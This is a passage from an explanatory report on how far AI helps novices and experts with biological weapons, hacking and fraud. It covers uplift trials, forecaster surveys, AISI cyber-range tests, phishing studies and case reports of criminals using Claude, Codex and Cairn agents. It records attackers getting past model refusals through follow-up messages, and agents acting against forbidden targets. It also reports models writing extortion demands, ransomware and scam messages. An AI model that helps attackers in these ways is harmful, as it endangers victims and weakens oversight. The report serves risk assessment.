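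A useful trial could give three groups of novices the same harmless task as a stand-in for the simplest route, chosen by people cleared to know that route. One group would get only a correct written procedure, another the procedure and an LLM, and the third the procedure and an experienced supervisor. If the procedure-only group did nearly as well as the supervised group after a few months, SecureBio would be right that routine skills are enough. If only supervised people succeeded, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would be right about hands-on teaching. Comparing the LLM group with the other two would show how much of a teacher's role a model can fill. Active Site's trial had no supervised group and gave nobody a procedure.

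Participants would also have to use the product of each step in the next, because she thinks joining the stages is a large part of the difficulty. To test the paradox of uplift, researchers could plant known errors in the model's advice and count how many participants noticed them before and after an experiment failed.

No ethical trial could test every stage of making a biological weapon. *Bio hazards* reports that making parts of a weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers at Microsoft designed 76,000 modified DNA sequences to test whether suppliers' checks would catch them, but made none of them after a warning that others might see making them as weapons development. Public experiments have also not tested whether AI helps people keep production going long enough to make a weapon at scale. Trials with harmless stand-ins could therefore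 settle much of the argument about basic skills, but much less of the argument about later stages. The files on failed plots may be the best source on those stages. A record of what the Hyderabad doctor asked the chatbot, what he did with the answers and where he got stuck would be more informative than another general argument about tacit knowledge.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends watching scientists who use AI in real experiments to see what goes wrong and how they fix it. This would be cheap and legal, but it would reveal less about novices, who lack the scientists' training.

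### What forecasters expected

Before the results of Active Site's trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them (Parry et al.). The table gives their median predictions of how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

| Who predicted | Internet only | With LLMs |
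|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, but with only 17 virologists, the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The virologists' error was mostly about novices rather than AI. They thought nearly a third of novices would succeed with only the internet, and that LLMs would raise that rate by a third. The superforecasters were much closer on the success rates but expected LLMs to double them. Measured by the risk ratio, the virologists predicted uplift better. The predicted risk ratios are ratios of medians, so they are only a rough guide to what individuals believed. Experts may forget how hard their work was to learn, which would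 fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that people are unaware of some of their own skills.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The definition includes laboratory accidents and doesn't require that anyone used AI. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

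Three months later, 65 of the 77 people answered again after learning the trial's results, and the median estimate fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although the survey's summary states that most forecasters lowered theirs slightly. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results, the estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. A constant risk of 0.2% a year would add up to about 2% over a decade.

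The respondents also considered what they would believe if a repeat of the trial with newer models came out differently.

| Imagined success rate with LLMs | Median risk of a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The middle row describes a fivefold gain over a control group that stays at 5%. The forecasters thought this gain would roughly double the risk, which suggests that they saw novices as only part of the problem. The three medians lie close to a straight line, and extending that line to a success rate of zero gives a risk of about 0.2%. The medians are rounded, so this is a rough inference, but it implies that around two-thirds of the 0.3% comes from something other than newly capable novices, such as accidents, states or trained scientists. The forecasters would also have taken a striking trial result as a sign that AI was improving in general, so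 some of the increase may not come from novices either.

It is hard to tell how far to trust these estimates, because nobody can check them within a useful time. A year without an outbreak would be almost equally likely whether the annual risk was 0.2%, 0.3% or 1%. Accuracy in predicting the trial doesn't show which estimate to trust, because the best predictors' estimates of outbreak risk still varied by a factor of about 70. The answers were much closer together in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign of growing consensus. But respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, and people can move towards the group without learning anything about the risk.

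The change in the estimates is more informative than their level. After people who had expected LLMs to more than double the success rate learned that the trial had found no gain, their typical estimate of the probability of catastrophe fell by only a tenth of a percentage point. They evidently did not think novices' laboratory performance in 2025 was the main thing preventing an outbreak.

After seeing the results, the respondents expected 7% of people with LLMs to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The 2026 figure looks low because it allows for almost no improvement over a year in which models stopped making several of the errors that had ruined participants' plans. Parry and colleagues also note that AI benchmark scores have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. The respondents had just overestimated LLMs and may have overcorrected.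 *Bio hazards* reported in May that a follow-up trial was due later in 2026, so there should soon be some evidence on this forecast, unlike the ones about outbreaks. If the follow-up is as small as the original, though, it could not reliably distinguish a 7% success rate from a 10% one.

### Experts first, or novices by weight of numbers

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. An embittered early-career virologist may need help with only one or two problems, and is better able than a novice to catch a model's mistakes. Past cases support this concern, since Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme relied on people with scientific training and the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was an expert.

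If this is right, skilled people will benefit from each improvement in AI well before novices do. A developer that waited for novices to succeed in a trial before tightening its safeguards would therefore act late. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, is among the researchers who told *Bio hazards* they were particularly concerned about people with some expertise.

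The reply is that novices are far more numerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that renting a powerful model gives intelligence to malicious people of average ability, and that there may be many such people. At present, people who want to kill on a large scale rarely know how. The US awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, and hardly any of their holders have ever attacked anyone.

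A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. It assumes that one American adult in a million would attempt a biological attack, regardless of education. Multiplying the annual numbers of degrees and doctorates by 25 years gives the approximate size of the trained groups. The chances of success below are invented.

| Group | People | Would-be attackers | Chance of success, without and with AI | Additional successes |
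|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biology degree | 250 million | 250 | 0.001%, 0.01% | 0.02 |
| Biology degree | 3.3 million | 3.3 | 1%, 5% | 0.13 |
| Biology doctorate | 250,000 | 0.25 | 10%, 20% | 0.03 |

With these figures, most of the added danger comes from people with a degree, who are more capable than novices and more numerous than experts. But if AI raised the novices' chance of success to 0.1% instead of 0.01%, they would account for about 0.25 additional successes, more than the other two groups together. Because there are so many novices, the total depends heavily on whether their chance of success is practically zero or just very small. A trial of a few hundred people could not distinguish a 0.01% chance from a 0.1% chance.

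The assumption that all groups are equally willing to attack is also a guess. Batalis told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use them, and years of training for a career in medicine or research may select against people who would. But the table also doesn't account for the fact that one expert can do more damage per attempt than many novices.

The two positions are compatible if they describe different times. Experts and people with some training could become more dangerous first, and novices could overtake them later if models became good enough to guide them through the whole process. However, most of the evidence so far is about novices, not the people who could become more dangerous first. *Bio hazards* notes that the field still lacks good data on whether AI helps experienced biologists more than novices, and Active Site's researchers are also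 interested in "power users", who are unusually good at getting results from models. A trial of people with a biology degree and some laboratory experience would be harder to run because their skills vary so much, but each participant could work both with and without an LLM, as some of the novices studied by Zhang and colleagues did.

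## Controlled tests of hacking and fraud

A novice in Active Site's laboratory had to grow the cells by hand, whatever the model advised, but hacking takes place entirely on computers. A model running as an agent can type the commands, read the results and try again, so its user may need little skill. Less time is also lost to mistakes than in a laboratory, because a failed command usually takes only seconds and produces an error message that the agent can use in its next attempt.

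Someone who asks a chatbot for advice still has to carry it out, so the result depends on the person as well as the model. With an agent, the user may only have to choose a target, start the agent and pay the bill. Most tests of agents have no human participants, so they do not measure uplift directly. But the less the user has to do, the closer the agent's success rate is to that of a novice running it.

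### Simulated company networks

Researchers test agents on a whole attack by building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks containing computers, services and weaknesses. An agent has to get through a range in stages, much as an intruder would in a real company's network. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

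The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI systems still could not reliably carry out long cyberattacks without human help, according to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step cyberattack test. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

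A 30% success rate is more dangerous in hacking than in laboratory work. If attempts are independent, someone who runs the agent five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, a failed attempt can alert the victim, and AISI's range had no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its computers. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research area, starting without a password for any part of the network.

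AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
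| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be far above GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). These sums are well within a private individual's budget. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer.

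### The conditions of the test

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and warns that the results do not describe the models in public use. The results show what GPT-6.2 Astra could do for a user with unrestricted access or a thief who stole the model.

The network's automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. This matters more for a slow attack than for a fast one. GPT-6.2 Astra was active for a median of more than 15 hours, which would give a competent security team plenty of time to notice it. Many small organisations have no such team, so the lack of defenders makes the test less realistic for a bank than for a dental practice.

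A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The test therefore does not show whether the models would have got past that outer layer. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in a simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Other differences could make the test harder than attacking a real company. Zero Energy had no real users who might fall for a trick, and none of the forgotten old systems that most organisations accumulate. AISI also thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

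The AI security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, asking it to find previously unreported weaknesses in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, "Elite". The improvement is large but less complete than AISI's result might suggest, because an agent that always gets through one well-built network can still fail on most products it examines for new flaws.

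### When novices had chatbots

The largest randomised trial of how much AI helps people hack had 157 participants, ranging from novices to people with technical skills. RAND ran it for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results. Half the participants could use chatbots such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. Both groups had eight hours for practice challenges that included three complete attack chains.

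On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. The gains in completion and speed were generally not statistically significant. If half of the participants were novices, each novice group had about 39 people. With groups that size and a success rate near one half, chance alone would produce a gap of 18 points or more about one time in nine.

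The speed comparison is also limited because it includes only people who finished. If some slower participants finished only because they had AI, they would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the benefit.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Chatbots helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to continue, but did not make them better at every later step. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), a case study of a beginner's entry into hacking competitions, similarly found that AI tools helped by providing an overview and some structure. It was not a trial, so it cannot show how much the tools helped.

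Safeguards slowed people down in RAND's trial but did not reliably stop them. Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those, or about one in five of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-up messages to get an answer. Removing the safeguards would probably have increased the uplift, and better refusals might have reduced it.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), an older study by Meta, gives even less support for a large effect. In it, 31 offensive-security experts and 31 technical employees without that expertise spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both a search engine and Meta's Llama 3. Meta found no statistically significant uplift. Because everyone used the model second, the study could not separate its effect from the effects of practice or differences between the challenges. Llama 3 is also long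 out of date.

### When an agent did the work

In April 2026, RAND's researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that the agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

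These models were publicly available. Nearly everyone in the human trial had failed the harder challenges, but within a few months the success rate on those challenges rose from almost zero to 100%. This is the strongest evidence so far that ordinary access can give unskilled people new hacking abilities.

It is still an inference, because no novices took part in the second study. The researchers knew the challenges had solutions and could recognise when the agent was stuck. A beginner would also have had to install the agent, which Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge may daunt some people. In one case, a model used a different model's earlier progress on the same target, which made the attempt easier than a fresh start. The comparison also combines two changes, from 2025 to 2026 models and from chatbots to agents, so it cannot show which mattered more.

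A repeat with an ordinary account might also end in refusals, now that Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work.

### People working with agents

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial in which 40 people carried out a penetration test, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses in a network. The researchers matched participants in 20 pairs, mainly by experience of such tests, and randomly chose which member of each pair could use an AI agent. The agent was Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, which they chose partly because it rarely interrupted the work with refusals. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of the network. The researchers also ran the agent once without a person.

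| Measure | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of weaknesses demonstrated | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.8 | 66.0 | 76 |
| Got into the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Actions against forbidden targets, in total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The person with AI found more weaknesses than their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand trials. Participants with AI were also 4.3 times as likely to get into the internal network. The interval around that ratio is wide, from roughly 1.5 to 13, but it is entirely above 1, the value that would mean no effect. Unlike the RAND trial's results, these are clear experimental evidence that AI makes people more successful at hacking.

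It does not show the same for complete beginners. All 40 participants gained a foothold in the outer part of the network, so even the least experienced could do something useful without AI. The best individual score came from someone working without it.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people and agents together can get further than either alone, because the agent working alone found many weaknesses but never reached the internal network. That agent had only one run, which is too little to support the conclusion firmly. Even if it had the same 65% chance of reaching the network as the people using it, it would fail about one run in three. Better support comes from the records of the 20 people with AI, who intervened 1,131 times, nearly half of them to tell the agent what to do next. It is unknown how much a complete novice could contribute this way.

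An honest tester would worry more than a criminal about the actions against forbidden targets. But these actions also suggest that a poorly supervised agent can be indiscriminate, and on a defended network such stray activity could expose an attacker. Four people accounted for 87% of the actions, so some users controlled their agents much better than others.

### Whether skill still matters

Other studies differ on who gains most. *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), from the French research centre EURECOM, summarises an experiment in which people tried to work out how programs functioned without the original code. Novices with an LLM nearly doubled their rate of understanding and caught up with the experts, who gained little. When the LLM confidently described a security flaw that did not exist, experts often pursued it and lost more time than they had saved elsewhere. Understanding a program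 is only part of an attack, and novices who can follow an explanation may still be unable to act on it.

By contrast, less skilled teams did worse with AI in a hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box, while experienced teams gained from it, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The contest compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. The AI tools were not assigned at random, so the weak teams that chose AI may have been weaker from the start, or may have chosen it because they were struggling.

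Novices seemed to gain more than technical participants in RAND's trial, which fits EURECOM's pattern. The results could all be right if AI raises beginners to a basic level on short tasks, while people who can tell when an agent is going wrong do better on long ones. That advantage should shrink as agents need less correction. AISI's agents had no human guidance on Zero Energy, so a user's skill made no difference to the result.

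None of the published trials described here compared complete novices using a 2026 agent with novices using ordinary hacking tools. To measure how much protection the model's safeguards provide, such a trial would need one group using the public version and another using a version with the safeguards removed. It would cost much less than Active Site's trial because it needs no laboratory and the same network can be copied for every participant.

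### Deceptive messages

Fraud also takes place largely on computers, but a scam has to persuade a person. Researchers therefore usually send people harmless imitations of phishing messages and count how many respond. Phishing messages are meant to get the recipient to click a link or give something away.

Early models could save time without writing better phishing messages. In *AI vs. human deceit* (2023), Carruthers describes a test by IBM on employees of a healthcare company. About 14% clicked a link in a phishing message written by IBM's specialists, and 11% in one written by ChatGPT. The specialists took about 16 hours and the model took five minutes. The time saved per recipient is small when a message goes to many people, since 16 hours of work spread over 800 recipients is 72 seconds each.

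The saving matters more when each message has to fit its recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested such messages on 101 volunteers in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). An AI system researched each person online and wrote a personal message. Of the people who received these messages, 54% clicked, the same share as for messages written by human experts. The share was 56% when a person checked and adjusted the AI's work, and 12% for generic junk messages.

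Each group had about 25 people, so the true difference between the experts and the AI could be more than 20 points in either direction. The gap between 54% and 12% is more certain, but it mostly shows the value of personalized messages, which criminals could already write by hand. AI lowers the cost of producing them. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make such campaigns up to 50 times as profitable when they reach enough people, though this estimate is based on an economic model, not observed crimes.

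Later results suggest that AI has overtaken specialists at writing these messages. Hoxhunt, which sells training in recognising phishing, found its AI agent 31% less effective than its human specialists in 2023 but 24% more effective in March 2025. The company benefits from alarming results, though it also published the earlier ones, in which its AI did worse.

Response rates depend heavily on the audience and the message. In 2025 Reuters worked with Heiding to send phishing messages written by public chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked a link. The test had no human-written messages for comparison, so it measures the volunteers' vulnerability but not how much AI helps an attacker. It is still closer to what an individual with an ordinary account could do, because it used public chatbots.

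Many frauds depend on a long conversation rather than a single message. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared AI and human operators who each built a friendly relationship with participants by text. When the operators then made a harmless request, 46% of participants complied with the AI and 18% with the humans. An AI system can also hold far more conversations at once than a human fraudster can.

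All of these comparisons are between AI and experts, paid operators or junk mail. None of them measures how much AI helps a novice, which would require comparing ordinary people who write scams with an LLM to similar people who use a search engine and old examples. A novice who writes badly could gain much more than an expert does, but one who can already copy a successful scam might gain mostly speed.

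### From access to money

A hacking test usually ends when the agent controls a computer or finds a hidden piece of text. A criminal who wants money must also find a victim worth attacking, obtain something that the victim will pay for or that others will buy, and collect the payment without being traced by the police. AISI gave its agents one narrow goal on Zero Energy and did not ask them to do any of this.

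These later stages could greatly reduce the number of successful crimes without making attacks too expensive. If only one intrusion in 20 (an invented figure) brought in money, a cost of $168 per intrusion would become $3,360 per paying victim. A private individual could still afford that, and a single ransom could repay it many times over. The risk of arrest, which no simulation includes, may deter more people than the cost.

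Phishing experiments stop even earlier, at the click. Someone who clicks a link may become suspicious at the next page, and a bank may block the transfer. Volunteers also receive messages that a mail provider's filters might have caught. A click rate of 54% is therefore an upper limit on the share of volunteers who would lose money, and the true share could be a small fraction of that. But an attacker who wants to damage a victim rather than profit can skip most of these later stages, so a test that ends with control of the network covers nearly the whole attack.

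## Reports of cybercrime by people using public models

AI developers and security companies have used records of the instructions criminals gave to AI models to describe real intrusions and frauds. Copies of these instructions can remain with the developer or on the attacker's own computer. They provide evidence about real criminals, who do not volunteer for trials.

### How a case becomes public

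An AI developer usually starts an investigation from a suspicious account. It can read the user's requests in detail but often has to infer what happened to the victim. It bans the account and sometimes publishes the case. A security company is more likely to start from a server that a criminal left unprotected, which may hold stolen data, attack plans and logs of the AI sessions.

Investigators then judge the person's skill from the wording of the requests, the quality of the code and the mistakes. This is difficult because an expert in a hurry may type the same vague instruction as a beginner.

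Anthropic judges how much AI helped by the speed, scale and depth of each operation. It has no control group, so its investigators have to estimate what the person would have done without AI.

Published cases are also selected for being unusual. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it has identified, not as typical misuse. Such a collection can prove that a kind of misuse has happened, but not how often. It would not include, for example, a person who paid for a month's subscription, failed to break into anything and gave up.

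Security companies' cases have a different bias, because criminals who leave their servers open are easier to catch than careful ones. Careless criminals are probably also less skilled, so these cases may make criminals who use AI look less skilled than they are on average.

### Six hundred firewalls

In early 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal or very small group broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Firewalls control the traffic entering and leaving an organisation's network. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the campaign, which Amazon's investigators discovered by finding the attacker's files on a publicly accessible server.

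The attacker entered about 15 firewalls a day from 11 January to 18 February. The devices had weak passwords, no second login check and controls that anyone on the internet could reach. AWS did not see the attacker use flaws in the firewalls' software. Some firewalls belonged to the same organisation, so there were fewer than 600 victims.

The attacker used LLMs from at least two companies to plan attacks, write software and report on progress. AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The LLMs' commands were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan and could not repair failed attacks.

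The attacker's notes record repeated failures against targets with up-to-date software or closed entry points. One assessment described a victim's most important systems as "well-protected". In such cases the attacker moved on to other targets.

AI seems to have greatly increased the number of organisations this person could attack, but to have improved their chance of defeating a good defence much less. Attacking many organisations can still do a lot of damage. If just one firewall in 100 were badly protected (an invented figure), someone who tried 60,000 would get into 600. AWS also found that the attacker had taken complete databases of login details from several organisations and targeted their backups, as criminals often do before demanding a ransom.

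Much of this was possible without AI. The attacker relied heavily on free security tools that professionals also use. In 2016, three college-age Americans created Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers that grew to roughly 600,000 devices by exploiting factory-set passwords. But they could program, and they mostly used the devices to flood websites with traffic, without exploring the networks the devices were connected to.

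Without AI, a patient beginner could probably have learned to run the free tools and got through many of the same firewalls. Writing software to sort the stolen data and navigating so many unfamiliar networks in under six weeks would have been much harder. AWS says the amount and variety of custom software would normally suggest a well-funded development team. AI therefore probably helped a little with getting through the firewalls and more with using that access.

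Outsiders can't check this estimate against the attacker's full conversations. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, did not name the AI services involved (The Record, *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says*). It is also unclear how many requests those services refused.

### Extortion and ransomware in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic had reported a more damaging use of the same kind of help. A criminal used Claude to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, the criminal targeted 17 organisations in one month, in healthcare, government and religion. The criminal used Claude to help decide how to enter networks and which data to take, and to write extortion demands, some for more than $500,000. Any payments may have been far smaller than the demands.

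Data extortion was an established business long before this case, and gangs with several members could attack as many organisations in a month. The work of breaking in, reading the stolen files and writing a separate threat for each victim would have seriously limited one person. Claude seems to have removed much of that work. The case is weaker evidence about beginners, since someone who can direct such a campaign may have been able to carry out a smaller one without Claude.

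The August 2025 report also describes a person who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The packages cost between $400 and $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or repaired the core of the product without Claude.

If that judgement is right, AI helped the seller a great deal. The buyers gained much less, because they could already rent ransomware from established gangs for a share of the proceeds, and the code of several well-known ransomware programs had leaked by 2022. Another supplier might lower the price or attract a few new customers, but it would not give buyers an ability they had lacked.

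### Individuals and small groups in 2026

The September 2026 report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the most capable attackers it describes worked for states or probably did. One Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, including Ukrainian and other European government bodies, and used AI to rebuild its software whenever security products detected it. Such groups have money, training and protection from arrest, so their results do not show what a private individual could do.

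A French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons, is a better example. Anthropic attributes the whole campaign to one person. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations in the spring of 2026, including European political parties, media outlets and think-tanks, and got into at least 14. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management service, some of which included people's political opinions, and built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement.

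This person had some ability, since the campaign used custom software and exploited a previously undocumented flaw in a common website system on at least four sites. Claude helped develop the attack on that flaw. Without AI, a competent lone hacker might have broken into several of these organisations over a longer period. Building the search engine and filling it with tens of millions of rows of personal data would have taken one person much longer.

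The campaign also ran for a month on access stolen from Anthropic's paying customers. The hacktivist had not signed up for an account, so an identity check at sign-up would not have caught them.

In another of the cases, Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates studying computing and communications in Hunan. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. Both belonged to a larger group, which Anthropic classes as an espionage operation. CyberScoop's summary of the case as an "exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates" makes it sound more amateur than it was.

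The group targeted about 50 organisations and used Claude to search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. One of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Some of these may not be real, but the group confirmed several flaws in one major security product in its own laboratory. Students with this background could have found some flaws without AI, but probably not at that rate. The case shows what AI can add to technical training, but it is poor evidence of how much AI helps people without that training.

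Experience mattered in the purely criminal cases too. Anthropic found several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective already known for large data thefts. One went from a single stolen login code to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 organisations that used its software. ShinyHunters' methods worked before its affiliates had AI agents, so the agents mainly increased their speed and the number of victims each person could handle.

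One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to gain access to an unreleased version of Claude, but every attempt failed. The cyberattacks in the report involved only models weaker than Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's strongest.

### A company of invented lovers

A business ran the largest fraud in the September report. The business, a studio in China, had more than 20 dating apps that advertised real people and charged users to keep talking, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI characters. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 characters powered by Claude exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people.

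Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. If a paid writer could manage 500 messages a day (an invented figure), the studio would have needed about 340 writers. Fraudsters have long employed people to do this work, so AI made an existing kind of fraud cheaper. The studio still had to hire people for live video calls, which helped convince suspicious users.

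An individual would struggle to build and promote 20 apps, but could rent part of the system. The August 2025 report describes a bot on the messaging service Telegram that wrote romantic messages for other scammers. Someone who writes badly or doesn't speak the victim's language could gain a great deal from the bot without knowing anything about AI. Before LLMs, that person could have copied old messages or used a translation tool, but would have had trouble keeping up convincing conversations with many victims at once.

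### One hacker and more than 100 companies

In October 2026, Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The story came from research by Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge.

Fagerland had been searching the internet for exposed copies of Cairn, a free platform that coordinates AI agents. Starting about 2 October, he found about two dozen that people were using maliciously, and he could watch the agents work. According to Fagerland, the hacker left almost everything to the agents, which spent hours probing and breaking into each target without human help.

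This is stronger evidence of what AI did than Amazon had in the firewall case, because Fagerland saw the attacks happening, whereas Amazon had to infer the AI's role from files left behind. Reuters also reviewed the hacker's activity and identified the victims, whom Fagerland's report had not named. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, and access to a company's website may fall far short of access to its internal network.

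Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that researchers estimated the cost at about $5,000, or less than $50 for each company. A private individual could easily afford that. If the estimate doesn't cover the whole campaign, it leaves out failed attempts, but even several times that amount would be cheap.

The hacker's own skill is harder to establish. The hacker did almost none of the work, which shows how little skill the job required, but an experienced attacker might also delegate everything to save time.

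Other people were using Cairn in the same period. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) counts at least three attackers or groups. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, in a separate campaign, Chinese-speaking attackers gained access to, or data from, 10 of the at least 19 organisations they targeted. Their success rate was at most 53%, and could be much lower if they had uncounted targets.

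AI agents can work on an attack for hours and still fail. Amazon studied a China-linked attacker who used the AI tool Cairn against universities in East Asia. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes one attempt in which the agents took 148 actions over 16 hours and failed. In another, they spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of login details without success. However, the same attacker may have found a previously unknown flaw, which takes more than guessing passwords.

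Ordinary attack software has long been able to check thousands of websites for known weaknesses. A beginner using it could probably have entered some of the 100 companies' sites. But that software mostly follows fixed rules, so a person has to interpret the results and decide what to try next. AI agents can do both for many targets at once. A person working alone for a few weeks with existing tools would therefore have been less likely to manage the attacks in the October case than those in the firewall case.

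### Beginners and experts with the same models

The most direct evidence about a real beginner comes from more than 1,000 AI sessions that the security researchers OALABS recovered from a server used by one attacker. He had broken into 14 companies with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), many of his instructions were vague and showed little skill. The agents looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code, checked that it worked and collected the data.

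In RAND's test with Claude Code, researchers using simple prompts solved challenges that nearly all the human participants failed. The OALABS case suggests that something similar can happen on real companies' networks. With ordinary hacking tools, this man would have had to choose a tool for each target and understand its results, and his sessions suggest that he depended on the agents for both. He might have learned to do these things himself, given enough time. Nobody knows how many people with similar skills tried the same thing and failed.

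Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, studied a larger collection of logs that attackers had left behind and found that their results depended largely on the skill they already had. Safeguards made little difference because most attackers persuaded the models to help. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that people of every skill level mostly used closed models, whose makers can enforce safeguards.

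One beginner Talos described wanted to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. He understood little about programming, but a model built him a basic tool, and he appeared to control nearly 2,000 hijacked television devices. The model's objections grew stronger as his purpose became clear, which made the tool hard to repair or improve. He could have avoided this trouble by renting the same kind of attack, which criminals have sold cheaply for more than a decade.

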